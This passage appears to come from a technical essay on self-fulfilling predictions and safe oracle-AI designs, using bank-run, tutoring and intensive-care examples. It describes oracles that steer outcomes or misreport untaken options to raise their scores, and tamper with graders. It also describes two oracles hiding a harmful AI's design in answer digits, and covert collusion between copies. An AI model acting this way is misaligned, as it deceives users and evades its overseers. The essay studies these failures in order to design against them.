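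Armstrong also suggested estimating how far an answer could manipulate people by comparing an oracle's predictions with and without the assumption of erasure. If the prediction for the bank is 0.3 with erasure and 0.9 without it, the editor learns that the headline could matter a lot. However, a small difference does not prove safety. For a bank with a baseline of 0.1, both predictions could be 0.1, even though a forecast of 0.9 would also come true if printed.

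So the objection is right about depositors, whose losses depend on how other readers react. It is much weaker when the reader controls the response, as the school does.

### The low-bandwidth oracle

In Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the newspaper gives the oracle a short list of answers that people have already judged safe to read. The oracle picks one, the newspaper prints it, and a grader scores it against what then happens. Everyone can read every answer, so the oracle still has an incentive to influence events. But it cannot send a message that persuades people to release it, because no such message is on the list. Its reward must depend on one answer at a time, since a series of individually safe answers could add up to a dangerous message.

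This protects against long persuasive messages, but a single word can still cause a run on the newspaper's bank. Suppose the list contains only "run" and "no run", the oracle earns a point for being right, and depositors treat these answers as forecasts of 1 and 0. "Run" would be right with probability 0.946 and "no run" with probability 0.919, so the oracle answers "run".

Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge that this design works worst for questions where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely by naming it. They recommend questions that are "top answer preserving", meaning that the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle gives one. The question about the bank fails this test. If the newspaper prints nothing, the best guess is "no run", which is right with probability 0.7.

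A different list, containing only 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, could protect the bank. The oracle would choose 0.1 and be exactly right. But then the people who wrote the list would have determined the outcome, and the oracle could not warn anyone about a bank that would fail anyway.

The design can also handle questions whose answers are hard to check. To find a promising research project, a funder could ask the oracle to choose one from a list, fund both that project and another chosen at random, and reward the oracle according to how much better its choice did. The funder can judge the two projects subjectively, but the oracle would then gain by picking a project the funder will end up preferring.

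### Limits on topic, horizon and audience

People could also restrict an oracle without changing how they reward it. The table compares these limits with Armstrong and O'Rourke's two designs.

| Restriction | Effect on the reaction map f |
|---|---|
| Only past or mathematical facts | Makes it constant |
| Only short-term forecasts | Usually flattens it |
| Only a few readers | Flattens it if those readers have little influence |
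| Rewards only for erased answers | Leaves it unchanged for printed answers, but removes the reward for exploiting it |
| A short list of answers | Leaves it unchanged, but allows fewer announcements |

Whether a bank had hidden losses last December is already settled, and so is whether a given number is prime. Publishing an answer can't change either fact, so an oracle rewarded only for accuracy on that question does best by being honest. This holds only if the grader checks the fact itself. If the grader relies on an auditor who reads the oracle's answer before deciding whether there were losses, the oracle is predicting the auditor's conclusion. As with Kripke's sentences, a reader can't tell this from the wording of the question.

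A constant map also leaves the oracle some freedom when a question has many correct answers. A request for a proof might have thousands, and accuracy does not determine which one the oracle gives. People can also still react to the answer. A true report that the bank had hidden losses could start a run, but the oracle would gain nothing from the run.

Short-term forecasts give people less time to react. Boeken and colleagues mention a 2021 project that forecast Covid-19 only over short periods, in which the forecasters expected new public health measures to have little effect. Suppose depositors at the bank with a baseline of 0.3 have a chance w of seeing the forecast in time to act on it. The chance of a run is then 0.3(1 − w) + w f(p). The next table shows what happens under the quadratic score if the newspaper prints every answer.

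| Chance that depositors can react in time, w | Self-consistent answers | Best-scoring forecast | Chance of a run after that forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 | 1 | 0.946 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.115 | 0.203 |
| 0.1 | 0.294 | 0.270 | 0.292 |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Halving the depositors' chance to react leaves only one self-consistent answer, but the oracle still gains by understating the risk of a run. If their chance to react is cut to a tenth, the oracle understates that risk by only about two percentage points.

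The drawback is that a forecast made too late to start a run probably also comes too late to prevent one. How short the term must be also depends on the subject, since automated traders can react to a forecast in less than a second. And a long series of short-term forecasts can gradually steer events, as in Bengio and colleagues' example of the number that moves up or down by one.

A small audience has the same effect as a short horizon if its members are ordinary depositors. But one powerful reader can matter more than thousands of others. The school's reaction map jumps by 0.2 even if only the head teacher sees the forecast, and the governor of a central bank could decide whether a bank survives. A private forecast may also leak. The map is certain to be constant only if nobody reads the answer until the event is over.

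### When there are several oracles

Erasing one oracle's answer leaves the others visible. Suppose two newspapers use separate counterfactual oracles for the same bank, each with its own random draw. Suppose also that depositors react to one printed forecast as they would to two identical ones. If the draw erases the first oracle's answer, depositors almost always still see the second's. So if the first oracle answers a and the second answers b, the correct answer is close to f(b) for the first and f(a) for the second.

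As both oracles learn from their erased cases, their answers drift from 0.3 to close to 0.1, or from 0.65 to close to 0.9, much as they would under repeated retraining. Hudson and Treutlein describe the same problem using the example of two AI companies whose oracles forecast semiconductor prices.

A shared random draw would solve the problem, because it would erase both answers at once and both oracles would answer 0.3. For a similar reason, Armstrong and O'Rourke say that nobody should put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure. If people did, the first oracle would be predicting a world in which they read the second one's answer. Hudson and Treutlein expect people who want an answer to break this rule by asking again in different words. Answers to related questions can also reveal the hidden answer. For example, depositors can learn much the same thing from a printed forecast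 that the bank's shares will collapse as from a forecast of a run.

Asking about a world without the oracle is no better, since people there would have a reason to build another one. Hudson and Treutlein consider a world in which nobody can build an oracle. This would remove the loop, but that world might be too different from ours for the answers to be useful. Hudson and Treutlein also know of no way to train an oracle to predict that world, because developers cannot collect real outcomes from it.

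Very capable oracles might cooperate. The forum post *Hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles* describes two counterfactual oracles that each hide, in the least significant digits of their answers, the design of a harmful AI that would reward the other oracle. When the draw erases the first oracle's answer, people may still read the second's and build the AI it describes, which gives the first oracle its maximum reward. Neither oracle benefits from its own message, so each has a reason to send one only if it expects the other to do the same.

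A reply to the post argues that this could happen without any bargain. Each oracle might predict a world in which the other's message has already created the harmful AI, and honestly report the numbers that AI would produce. Those numbers would contain the same message. The reply suggests that an oracle should assume that every process that reasons as it does outputs nothing, but nobody has specified precisely how to identify those processes. A single random draw shared by both oracles looks like a simpler remedy, because whenever the grader scored an answer, nobody would have read either message.

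Using several low-bandwidth oracles together can create a similar problem. Suppose people are confident that any five-bit message is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes ten bits. They might ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the rest. Each half would be safe alone, but together they could form a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke would allow this only if people can check and reward the first half before asking for the second.

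### Learning from rare scored cases

If the draw erases 1% of answers, a newspaper that covers 100 similar banks a week gets one scored forecast a week. Estimating a 0.3 chance of a run to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 320 scored forecasts, or more than six years. Erasing 10% of answers would cut the time to a little over seven months, but the newspaper would lose a tenth of its forecasts.

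The forum discussion *Problems with counterfactual oracles* points out that giving printed answers zero reward can also slow learning. Under the simplest quadratic score, if the true chance is 0.3, an answer of 0.3 scores on average 0.04 points higher than an answer of 0.5. If the learner averages in zeros for the 99% of answers that the newspaper prints, the difference shrinks to 0.0004. One contributor suggested skipping the learning step for printed answers instead of recording a zero. Developers could also train the oracle on historical data first and use the erased cases only to keep it up to date.

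The erased cases have an advantage over historical data. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* explains that the draw happens after the oracle has answered, so the scored cases are a random sample of the questions people are asking now. If the oracle cannot predict the draw, it cannot behave differently in the scored cases.

### What the trained system is trying to do

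A reward rule determines which answers earn points, but the trained system may learn a different goal. One system might try to minimise the distance between its answer and the true outcome. Another might try to improve the score that the grader records, and would tamper with the grader if it could. Contributors to the discussion of *Counterfactual Oracles* noted that the two behave identically until the second has a chance to tamper. The three predictors that fit the same historical data pose a similar problem.

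Printed answers would also matter again to a system that cares about its total reward over many questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke's argument for safety assumes a secure grader and an oracle that cares only about the current question. *Counterfactual Oracles* therefore says it is wrong or misleading to call the designs "both safe and useful" without further work.

Removing the reward for a harmful answer also does not stop the oracle from giving one by accident, for example while it is still learning. In the discussion of *Problems with counterfactual oracles*, one contributor replied that a system is extremely unlikely to stumble on a message that persuades people to release it. This is convincing for long messages but not for forecasts of bank runs. A learner that tried whole percentages at random would give a forecast above 60% about two times in five, and any such forecast would make a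 run more likely than not.

### Honest answers with harmful content

Even a perfectly trained counterfactual oracle could pass on something dangerous from the world it predicts, in which nobody reads its answer. In the 2019 contest, Wei Dai suggested asking an oracle to predict the best posts that would appear on an AI safety forum if nobody saw its answer. This could speed up research by giving people the results early. But another contributor asked what would happen if a different AI had written some of those posts to manipulate readers. An accurate oracle would reproduce them. Dai suggested predicting a private forum within a research team instead, which lowers this risk but doesn't remove it.

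Another entry in *Contest* proposed asking the oracle to predict the most useful message that its users would write to their past selves after a week without an answer. The entry also noted that a harmful message could travel back through a chain of such predictions. Suppose a laboratory asks this question every day, and a harmful AI will take control of the laboratory on day 30. On day 24, the oracle predicts the message from day 31, which the harmful AI would write. The message persuades the laboratory's staff to start the AI at once. An oracle asked on day 18 about day 25 would also reproduce a message from the harmful AI, and the chain could continue back to the first day.

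One way to break the chain, which came out of the discussion, is for the laboratory to stop using oracles for seven days whenever the draw erases a seven-day forecast. Nobody then reads the day-24 answer in the world that the day-18 oracle predicts, so the harmful AI does not arrive early. The day-24 oracle can still pass on a message from day 31, but the message cannot travel any further back. The rule has to cover every oracle whose answers could reach the laboratory, including those that other organisations run.

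## Asking for forecasts conditional on the response

A conditional forecast gives a separate prediction for each response people might make, so they can read it and act on it. A counterfactual oracle's answer, by contrast, is correct only if nobody reads it. In the graduation example, the school asks for the pupil's chance of graduating if it pays for tutoring and the chance if it doesn't. The right answers are 0.8 and 0.6. Whichever option the school chooses, the number for that option stays correct, because the forecast can affect the pupil only through the tutoring. Both questions are therefore grounded, although the original question had no correct answer. The school also learns that tutoring raises the pupil's chance of graduating by 0.2, which it could not have learned from a single forecast.

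Boeken and colleagues use the same method to solve the problem in their Covid example, where no single forecast could be right because a forecast above 0.5 triggered social distancing. They ask for the chance of many infections without distancing, which is 1, and the chance with distancing, which is 0. A government that picks the response with the lower chance orders distancing, and few infections follow, as forecast. The forecast for no distancing is also correct, because many infections would have followed without the order.

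### When naming the response is enough

Suppose we know which things can affect which, but not how strongly or in which direction. Boeken and colleagues prove that we can then be sure a correct conditional forecast exists if and only if the published numbers can affect the outcome solely through the response.

To state this formally, write A for the response, Y for the outcome and F for the published list, which contains a forecast F(Y | A = a) for each response a. The list is correct if, for every a,

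F(Y | A = a) = P(Y | A = a, do(F)).

The outcome given the response is forecast-invariant if P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A). In other words, once we know the response, the published numbers make no further difference. A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each factor to the factors it directly affects. If no hidden factor affects both A and Y, the following statements about a graph are equivalent:

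1. Every causal model that fits the graph has a list of forecasts that is correct for the responses that can actually occur.
2. Every such model has a list that is correct for all responses, including those nobody makes.
3. In every such model, the outcome given the response is forecast-invariant.
4. In the graph, every path of arrows from F to Y passes through A.

If every path from the forecast to the outcome passes through A, the forecast cannot affect the outcome once the response is fixed. P(Y | A) is then the same whatever the oracle publishes, so the oracle can publish it and be correct. For the converse, suppose some path avoids A. Boeken and colleagues construct a model that fits the graph and in which any list the oracle publishes makes itself wrong. For example, the outcome might have a probability of 0.2 if 0.7 appears anywhere on the list, and 0.7 if it doesn't. A list without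 0.7 is wrong because the probability is then 0.7, and a list with 0.7 is wrong at that entry because the probability is then 0.2.

The theorem covers only what the graph alone can guarantee. A particular bank may still have a correct forecast when a path avoids the response. For example, the bank with f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p has one even if the question specifies no response.

Forecast-invariance also makes training easier. Boeken and colleagues prove that if every response sometimes occurs, a single round of retraining on conditional outcomes gives a correct forecast, and further rounds leave it unchanged. The proof assumes enough data and a model flexible enough to fit them. The school's single forecast hovered around 0.7 indefinitely, but a model trained on some pupils with tutoring and some without would learn to forecast 0.8 with tutoring and 0.6 without, and would keep those forecasts when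 retrained.

### Reactions that the question leaves out

In the Covid example, people may stay at home when they read a frightening forecast, whether or not the government orders them to. Suppose if the oracle publishes p as the chance of many infections without distancing, this private caution lowers the true chance to 1 − 0.5p. Publishing 1 then makes the true chance 0.5. A government that compares the published numbers would think distancing lowers the chance of many infections from 1 to 0, when the actual reduction is only from 0.5 to 0. The correct number to publish is 2/3, because the true chance is then also 2/3. If people's caution instead jumped at some threshold, there might be no correct number.

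The bank in the newspaper example has the same problem. Suppose the central bank is deciding whether to guarantee deposits, and the newspaper prints a forecast for each choice. The forecast for a trusted guarantee is grounded. Without a guarantee, depositors react to the number printed for that case, which could again be 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9. If the oracle gives both forecasts to the central bank in private, depositors have no forecast to react to, and the correct forecast without a guarantee is the baseline.

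Specifying what share of depositors withdraw would also make the question grounded. In the earlier example of a bank whose cash covers between 8% and 12% of depositors, the chance of failure is 0.25 if 9% withdraw and 0.75 if 11% do, whatever the newspaper prints. But a depositor wants to know how many others will withdraw, which these forecasts don't predict. Conditional forecasts are therefore most useful to a reader who controls the response, as the school does.

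A hidden common cause of the response and the outcome creates a different problem. Suppose half the banks in a region are weak, and only the central bank's inspectors know which. With an emergency loan, a weak bank has a 40% chance of a run and a sound bank has a 10% chance. If the published forecasts make loans look barely useful, the central bank lends only to weak banks, and 40% of the banks with loans suffer runs. If the forecasts make loans look very useful, it lends to every bank, and 25% of them suffer runs. The chance of a run given a loan therefore depends on the forecast, even though the forecast affects the banks only through the loans. The oracle could avoid this by forecasting what would happen given do(loan), or by giving separate forecasts for each of the inspectors' findings.

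### Lying about the option nobody takes

An oracle rewarded for accuracy may still misreport a conditional forecast, because nobody observes what would have happened under the options not taken. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm pointed this out in 2010. In Boeken and colleagues' version of their example, a user takes whichever of two options has the higher forecast chance of success. The true chances are 0.5 for option A and 0.25 for option B. The oracle earns the Brier score, a form of the quadratic score. It equals minus the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

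| Oracle's report | Forecast for A | Forecast for B | User takes | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.5 | 0.25 | A | −0.25 |
| Dishonest | 0.2 | 0.25 | B | −0.19 |

The oracle gains by understating option A's chance of success because option B's outcome is easier to predict. This halves the user's chance of success, but the user's records would show nothing wrong, because option B succeeds a quarter of the time, as forecast, and nobody tries option A.

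*Joint Scoring Rules* gives the example of an intensive-care unit whose patients have a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. The unit asks an oracle for the risk of death under each option and chooses the option with the lower forecast. If the oracle answers honestly, the unit gives extra care and the oracle's expected Brier score is −0.16. If the oracle instead says that extra care would raise the risk above 90%, the unit withholds it, and the oracle gets a higher expected score of −0.09 while 90 of every 100 patients die on average, instead of 20.

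In both examples the oracle is at least honest about the option the user takes. Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary scoring rule guarantees this for every way a user might respond. Their theorem covers any rule under which some false forecast of an easily predicted outcome scores less than an honest forecast of that outcome but more than an honest forecast of some harder-to-predict outcome. The quadratic and logarithmic scores both meet this condition. For any such rule, some way of choosing makes a false forecast about the option taken score higher than an honest one. This holds even if all the forecasts are forecast-invariant, and even if the user chooses partly at random, with some chance of taking each option.

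For example, suppose a firm launches a product only if its forecast chance of making a profit with the launch is at least 0.95, because a loss would ruin it. The true chance is 0.9 with the launch and 0.5 without it. If the oracle honestly reports both chances, the firm does not launch, and the oracle's expected score is −0.25. If the oracle instead reports 0.95 for the launch, the firm launches, and the expected score is about −0.09. The firm then faces a 10% chance of a loss, twice the most it meant to accept.

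The theorem still allows two kinds of fix. The user can commit to a particular way of choosing, or the oracle's reward can depend on more than its forecast for the chosen option and a single outcome.

### Paying by results

A user who always takes the option that looks best can pay the oracle according to how well things turn out. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer describe all the payment rules of this kind that reward an honest recommendation. Each amounts to giving or selling the oracle shares in the user's project.

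Suppose each share pays $1 if the project succeeds, and the user sells the first share for 1 cent, the second for 2 cents and so on. If the oracle recommends option A, each share is worth 50 cents, so it buys 50 shares for $12.75. They pay $25 on average, for an expected profit of $12.25. If it recommends option B, it buys 25 shares, for an expected profit of only $3. The oracle therefore recommends A, and the user can tell the chance of success from the number of shares it buys.

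These rules can strictly reward honesty only about the recommended option's expected value to the user. Suppose a central bank assigns a value of 1 to avoiding a run on a commercial bank, 0.5 to a run that the commercial bank survives, and 0 to its collapse. One plan is certain to lead to a run that the commercial bank survives. Another has a 50% chance of avoiding a run and a 50% chance of ending in collapse. Both plans have an expected value of 0.5, and no rule that always rewards the best recommendation can also reward the oracle for saying which kind of plan it is recommending. Any extra reward for accurate detail would give the oracle a reason to recommend predictable plans.

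Boeken and colleagues found a way around this for users who know that no two of their options are almost equally good. If every pair of options differs in expected value by more than 0.2, the user can add an accuracy bonus of at most 0.2. The bonus rewards a full and honest forecast of the recommended option, but it is too small for the predictor to gain by recommending a worse one. If two options might be almost equally good, the user has to reduce the bonus to almost zero.

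The main drawback of rewarding an oracle for good outcomes is that someone has to measure how good the outcomes are. *Joint Scoring Rules* notes that people find it hard to specify what they value, and that an outcome can change their values or their ability to report them honestly. An oracle rewarded according to its users' reported satisfaction would gain by manipulating those reports. Rewarding outcomes also gives the oracle a stake in what happens, which limiting it to answering questions was supposed to avoid.

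### Choosing at random

Another fix is to give every option some chance of being tried. In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) divide the oracle's score by the probability the user gave to the chosen option. They compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If any question might be marked, and rarely marked questions count for correspondingly more, students have no reason to neglect any question.

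Suppose the user takes the better-looking option with probability 0.95 and the other with probability 0.05. The oracle's expected score is then

0.95 × (score for the first ÷ 0.95) + 0.05 × (score for the second ÷ 0.05).

The probabilities cancel, leaving the sum of the two scores, so the oracle gains nothing by changing which option looks better. In Othman and Sandholm's example, honest forecasts score −0.44 in total, and understating the forecast for A as 0.2 lowers the total to −0.53.

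The drawback is that the user must sometimes take an option that looks bad. If the intensive-care unit withheld extra care from 5 of every 100 patients, 3.5 more of every 100 would die on average. It could withhold extra care from only one patient in a thousand, but it would then have to multiply the score for that patient by 1,000. A learner would need a huge number of cases to get a reliable signal from such rare, heavily weighted scores.

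Chen and colleagues prove that the user must give every option some chance of being chosen if several experts revise a shared forecast in turn and each should have a reason to be honest about every option. With a single expert, the user can leave options untested, but only for exceptional forecasts. The user doesn't have to fix the probabilities in advance, as long as the experts expect every option to have some chance and the user divides the scores by the probabilities actually used.

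### Scoring the estimated error

The method that Boeken and colleagues use to remove the penalty for uncertainty, described earlier for two similar banks, also works for conditional forecasts. Suppose an oracle gives the same forecast p for n similar cases in which users made the same response, and the event happened in a share r of them. The estimated penalty is

(r − p)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1).

The second term removes the part of the error that chance alone would produce. If 60 of 200 patients die after a forecast of 0.2, the penalty is about 0.009. The user calculates the penalty for each response that occurred and averages the penalties, weighting each by its number of cases. Each response needs at least two cases. The method doesn't require forecast-invariance, only that some forecast is correct for the responses that occur.

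But this does not fix Othman and Sandholm's example. An honest oracle has an expected penalty of zero, and so does one that understates A and is right about B. The oracle no longer gains by steering the user to B, but it loses nothing by doing so, because nobody tests its forecast for A. To give it a reason to be honest about both, the user would again have to sometimes try each option.

### Competition between predictors

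*Joint Scoring Rules* has two or more predictors forecast the same options and rewards each for being more accurate than the others. Each predictor receives its own score under a strictly proper rule, minus the average score of the others. With two predictors and the quadratic score, if the user takes an option whose true chance of success is q, the first predictor's expected reward for a forecast of p₁ against p₂ is

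(p₂ − q)² − (p₁ − q)².

The penalty for uncertainty cancels out because both predictors incur it. Steering the user towards an easier question would help the rival just as much, so a predictor gains no advantage by doing so.

The user also needs a rule for handling disagreement. In the main version, the user is optimistic, judging each option only by the most favourable forecast any predictor gives it, and then takes the option that looks best. We assume for now that both predictors know the true chances. The proof that this works concerns equilibria, where neither predictor could gain by changing only its own report. In any equilibrium, both predictors expect a reward of zero, because a predictor that expected less could get zero by copying its rival.

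Suppose both predictors understate option A as 0.2, so the user takes B. If one switches to the honest forecast of 0.5, the optimistic user takes A. The honest predictor is then exactly right and the other is off by 0.3, so the honest one gains 0.09, which means that both understating A is not an equilibrium.

Now suppose both predictors are honest about A but exaggerate B to 0.6, so the user takes B. If one predictor lowers its forecast for B to the true 0.25, the user still takes B because of the other's forecast, and the predictor that told the truth gains about 0.12. By the same reasoning, in every equilibrium both predictors report the truth about the best option, neither makes another option look better, and the user takes the best option.

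Predictors have less reason to be honest about options the user does not take. Both predictors could report 0.1 for option B instead of 0.25 without hurting their scores. But there is a limit to how badly they can misreport. If B's true chance were 0.4 and one predictor reported 0.1, the other could report 0.51. The user would then take B, and the second predictor would win because its forecast was closer to the truth.

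The user could make honesty strictly best for every option by choosing an option on which the predictors disagree whenever there is one. But if their forecasts contained any random error, the predictors would disagree about everything and the user would choose almost at random. It is safer to choose randomly among the options that look acceptable, which rewards honesty about all of them. Unlike the method of Chen and colleagues, this never requires the user to try an option that looks disastrous.

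*Joint Scoring Rules* also proves that, among rules that treat all options, outcomes and predictors alike, only zero-sum competition has these properties. Developers would therefore have to build in such competition deliberately, since other rewards are unlikely to produce honest conditional forecasts.

The method can handle long lists of options, so the options can be specific. This matters because a forecast about a vague option can still influence the outcome. The paper's example is a professor who asks for forecasts about nearby restaurants without saying what they would order. A forecast that the professor will not enjoy the meal might lead them to order something cheap. Naming each dish at each restaurant would prevent this, but might produce a thousand options. The professor can split the options in half, ask how lunch would turn out if they continued the search in each half, and repeat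 with the better half, which takes ten comparisons for 1,024 options.

Two predictors could also compete on an unconditional forecast, such as the newspaper's forecast of a bank run. Suppose the newspaper prints the first predictor's forecast, p, and shows it to a second predictor, whose forecast stays secret until Friday. The second predictor does best by answering f(p), so the first predictor's expected loss is (p − f(p))². Like the estimated penalty for two similar banks, this rewards self-consistent answers without favouring any one of them.

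### Tests in a toy environment

*Joint Scoring Rules* tests the method in a small simulation with eight options, eight possible outcomes and eight variables that describe the situation. A randomly generated neural network sets the true probability of each outcome under each option. A simulated user with random preferences reads the models' forecasts and picks an option at random, with better-looking options more likely to be picked. Training uses the logarithmic score and deliberately accounts for the effect of a forecast on the user's choice.

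The first experiment compared ordinary scoring with two kinds of competition. In one, called exact, a model competed against a frozen copy of itself that made identical forecasts. In the other, the researcher used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a model, to get two slightly different forecasts from the same model.

Models trained with ordinary scoring became the most accurate about the options the user took. Their accuracy across all eight options rose, then fell sharply, and the user's results stopped improving at about the same time. The less accurate a model's forecast for an option was, the more the model gained by keeping the user away from that option, so the distortion reinforced itself. With either kind of competition, accuracy across all options and the user's results both kept improving.

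The second experiment began with models that had already learned to steer the user. Competition between two different forecasts removed this behaviour faster and more completely than exact competition or a stop-gradient on the user's choice. The results did not change much when the researcher used the quadratic score, averaged the forecasts instead of taking the most favourable one, let more than two predictors compete, or first trained the models on historical data.

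Exact competition produced nearly the same adjustments as the stop-gradient, so its success adds little evidence for competition itself. The dropout results are stronger evidence, though the paper's explanation for why that version worked better, that it led the user to try a wider range of options, is speculative. The simulated user was easier to protect than the one in the main theorem, because random choice gave every option some chance of being tested. The results still held in one of the further checks, where the user chose only among the better half of the options.

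### Unequal knowledge

The proofs assume that all the predictors know the true probabilities. If one knows more than another, it can gain by steering the user towards questions where its advantage is largest.

Suppose option A has a 0.6 chance of success and option B has 0.5. Both predictors estimate A correctly, but the second wrongly estimates B at 0.3. If the first reports honestly, the user takes A and neither predictor gains. If it exaggerates B to 0.61, the user takes B, the worse option. The first predictor's error is then 0.11 and the second's is 0.2, so the first gains about 0.03. *Joint Scoring Rules* leaves the extension to predictors with different information for future work.

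This may matter little in practice if the predictors are about equally capable, since each would have to predict where the other was weak. But differences in knowledge would often be the reason developers want to combine predictors.

### Copies of one model

Two copies of the same model would have equal knowledge. They would also share the same mistakes, so neither could gain by correcting the other. But a shared honest mistake gives them no reason to manipulate the user.

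A more serious problem is that the proof requires each predictor to treat its rival's report as fixed. A causal predictor does this even when its rival is a copy, but an acausal predictor expects the copy to report whatever it reports itself. Each copy receives zero whether both understate option A or both are honest. Competition would then remove the reward for honesty along with the reward for lying, and any other preference the model had could determine what both copies reported.

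Deliberate collusion between different predictors is harder to sustain. Their rewards always add up to zero, so they can't both gain points by colluding, whereas the two counterfactual oracles that hid messages for each other could both earn the maximum reward. If two predictors agreed to understate option A, either could gain 0.09 by breaking the agreement. The agreement would hold only if both had a goal that outweighed points, such as getting the user to take option B.

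When developers train a model against a copy of itself, they can hold the copy's forecasts fixed while they adjust the model, as in the toy experiments. Each adjustment then favours honesty. But, as with training on historical data, developers might not be able to tell from the scores whether the model was causal or acausal.

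## Answering with a set chosen by a fixed rule

A depositor can't learn from a conditional forecast what other depositors will do, and a counterfactual forecast may stop being true once people read it. Under Heitzig's proposal, the oracle still influences its readers but no longer chooses between self-consistent answers. It reports a set of probabilities instead of a single number, and a rule that people fix in advance determines which set.

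Philosophers and statisticians use sets of probabilities, called credal sets, to describe uncertain opinions. A forecaster with poor data might put the chance of rain between 0.5 and 0.7. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares such a set to a committee whose members each hold one precise opinion that the evidence allows. Heitzig's sets arise instead because different ways of taking the oracle's report lead to different chances of a run. The oracle may therefore give a set even when it knows exactly how depositors would react to every possible report.

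### Which sets are self-consistent

We write f(C) for the chance of a run once the newspaper prints the set C. If C contains only the number p, f(C) is f(p). If the newspaper prints nothing, C is the empty set, ∅, so f(∅) is the baseline.

Requiring only that f(C) fall inside C is too weak. The set of all probabilities from 0 to 1 always passes that test, and so do 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 on their own, so the oracle would have even more answers to choose from than before. A set can also pass and still be wrong if readers take in only part of the report. Suppose depositors usually respond to a range as they would to its midpoint, and the newspaper prints "0.5 to 0.7". The chance of a run is then f(0.6) = 0.6, which is inside the range. But if they respond only to the upper end, the chance is 0.718, and if they respond only to the lower end, it is 0.476, both of which are outside the range.

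Heitzig therefore requires what he calls strong self-consistency:

C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

The right-hand side lists the chance of a run for every part C′ of the report that readers might adopt, including all of it and none of it. The set must contain exactly these chances.

Readers may ignore the report, so every strongly self-consistent set contains the baseline. A single number therefore qualifies only if it is the baseline. If a bank's baseline is 0.3, none of the three old answers qualifies alone, so the oracle can no longer pick one of them.

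### Building the set

Several sets may still qualify, so Heitzig's rule picks the smallest. The oracle starts from the empty set, works out the reaction to every part of its current set, collects those reactions into a new set, and repeats. In one version of the bank example, the baseline is 0.3 and depositors respond to the midpoint between the lowest and highest numbers in a report.

| Step | Parts that readers could adopt | Resulting set |
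|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 0.3 |
| 2 | Nothing; 0.3 | 0.3, 0.246 |
| 3 | Nothing; 0.3; 0.246; both numbers | 0.3, 0.246, 0.195, 0.220 |

The set never loses a value from one step to the next. Depositors' behaviour need not be monotonic, which was one reason Kripke's construction had no clear counterpart for the bank, but Heitzig handles this by including the reactions to every subset of the set. When the set grows, it keeps all its earlier subsets, and so all the reactions to them.

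The Knaster–Tarski theorem requires only that property. In 1927 Bronisław Knaster and Alfred Tarski proved that a rule that turns sets into sets leaves some set unchanged if enlarging the input never removes anything from the output. Tarski (1955), in *A Lattice-Theoretical Fixpoint Theorem and Its Applications*, extended this to any complete lattice, an ordered collection in which every group of members has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. He also proved that the fixed points form a complete lattice, so there is always a least one.

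To construct the least fixed point, call a set sealed if it contains the reaction to every part of it. The full range from 0 to 1 is sealed. Let M be the set of values that all sealed sets share. Any part of M is also a part of every sealed set, so the reaction to it lies in all of them, and M is sealed too. Now let N be the set of reactions to parts of M. Since M is sealed, N lies inside M. Any part of N is then a part of M, so the reaction to it is in N. This makes N sealed, so N contains M. M and N are therefore equal, which means M is strongly self-consistent. Every other strongly self-consistent set is sealed, so it contains M.

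This argument doesn't require continuity, so the rule gives an answer even when no single number can be right. The pupil's baseline chance is 0.6, but a report of 0.6 leads to a chance of 0.8, and a report of 0.8 leads back to 0.6. If the report contains both numbers, the school still either pays for tutoring or doesn't, so the chance is one of those two numbers and the construction stops at {0.6, 0.8}. For a grounded question, such as the return of the comet, every report leads to the same result, so the set contains only the ordinary answer.

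### Why the set must include its limits

In the bank's case the steps never end. Suppose depositors react to the lowest number in a report, or to the number its values approach if there is no lowest one. The construction then adds 0.3, 0.246, 0.195, 0.155 and so on, approaching 0.1 but never reaching it. Pooling the results of all the steps therefore gives an infinite list that omits 0.1. But depositors who read the whole list would react as if the forecast were 0.1, and the chance of a run would be f(0.1) = 0.1, which is not on the list.

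Heitzig's remedy is to allow only closed sets, which contain every value their members approach. If small changes in a report produce only small changes in the reaction, the pooled list plus its limits is the least fixed point among closed sets. If sets need not be closed, a least fixed point still exists, but the construction has to continue past infinitely many steps to reach it, as Kripke's sometimes does.

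### From the baseline to an equilibrium

The full construction quickly becomes unmanageable. A set of four values has 16 parts, so the fourth step can produce 16 values and the fifth 65,536. It can also produce a scatter of isolated numbers that no newspaper would want to print. Heitzig therefore considers reports that must be intervals, and proves a theorem that makes them easy to compute. It has two conditions:

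- f(p) is continuous, and raising a single-number forecast never makes the event less likely.
- Announcing a range never provokes a reaction outside the range of reactions to the individual numbers in it. Heitzig calls this "no overshoot".

The answer is then the interval between the baseline and the fixed point reached by repeatedly correcting the baseline. The oracle only has to simulate the editor's procedure from the baseline and report the range the drafts cover.

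For the newspaper's bank, a baseline of 0.3 leads down to 0.1, so the report is "0.1 to 0.3". A baseline of 0.7 leads up to 0.9, so the report is "0.7 to 0.9". (The bank's formula breaks the first condition very slightly for forecasts below 0.01, but neither calculation goes near them.) Whatever depositors take from the report, the chance of a run stays inside it:

| What depositors take from the report | Chance after "0.1 to 0.3" | Chance after "0.7 to 0.9" |
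|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.300 | 0.700 |
| The lower end | 0.100 | 0.718 |
| The midpoint | 0.158 | 0.821 |
| The upper end | 0.246 | 0.900 |

Heitzig rejects reporting the interval from the baseline to the nearest stable fixed point because that interval may not be self-consistent. For a bank with a baseline of 0.55, the nearest stable fixed point is 0.9, but correction leads from 0.55 down to 0.1. If the newspaper printed "0.55 to 0.9" and depositors focused on 0.55, the chance of a run would be 0.538, which is outside the interval.

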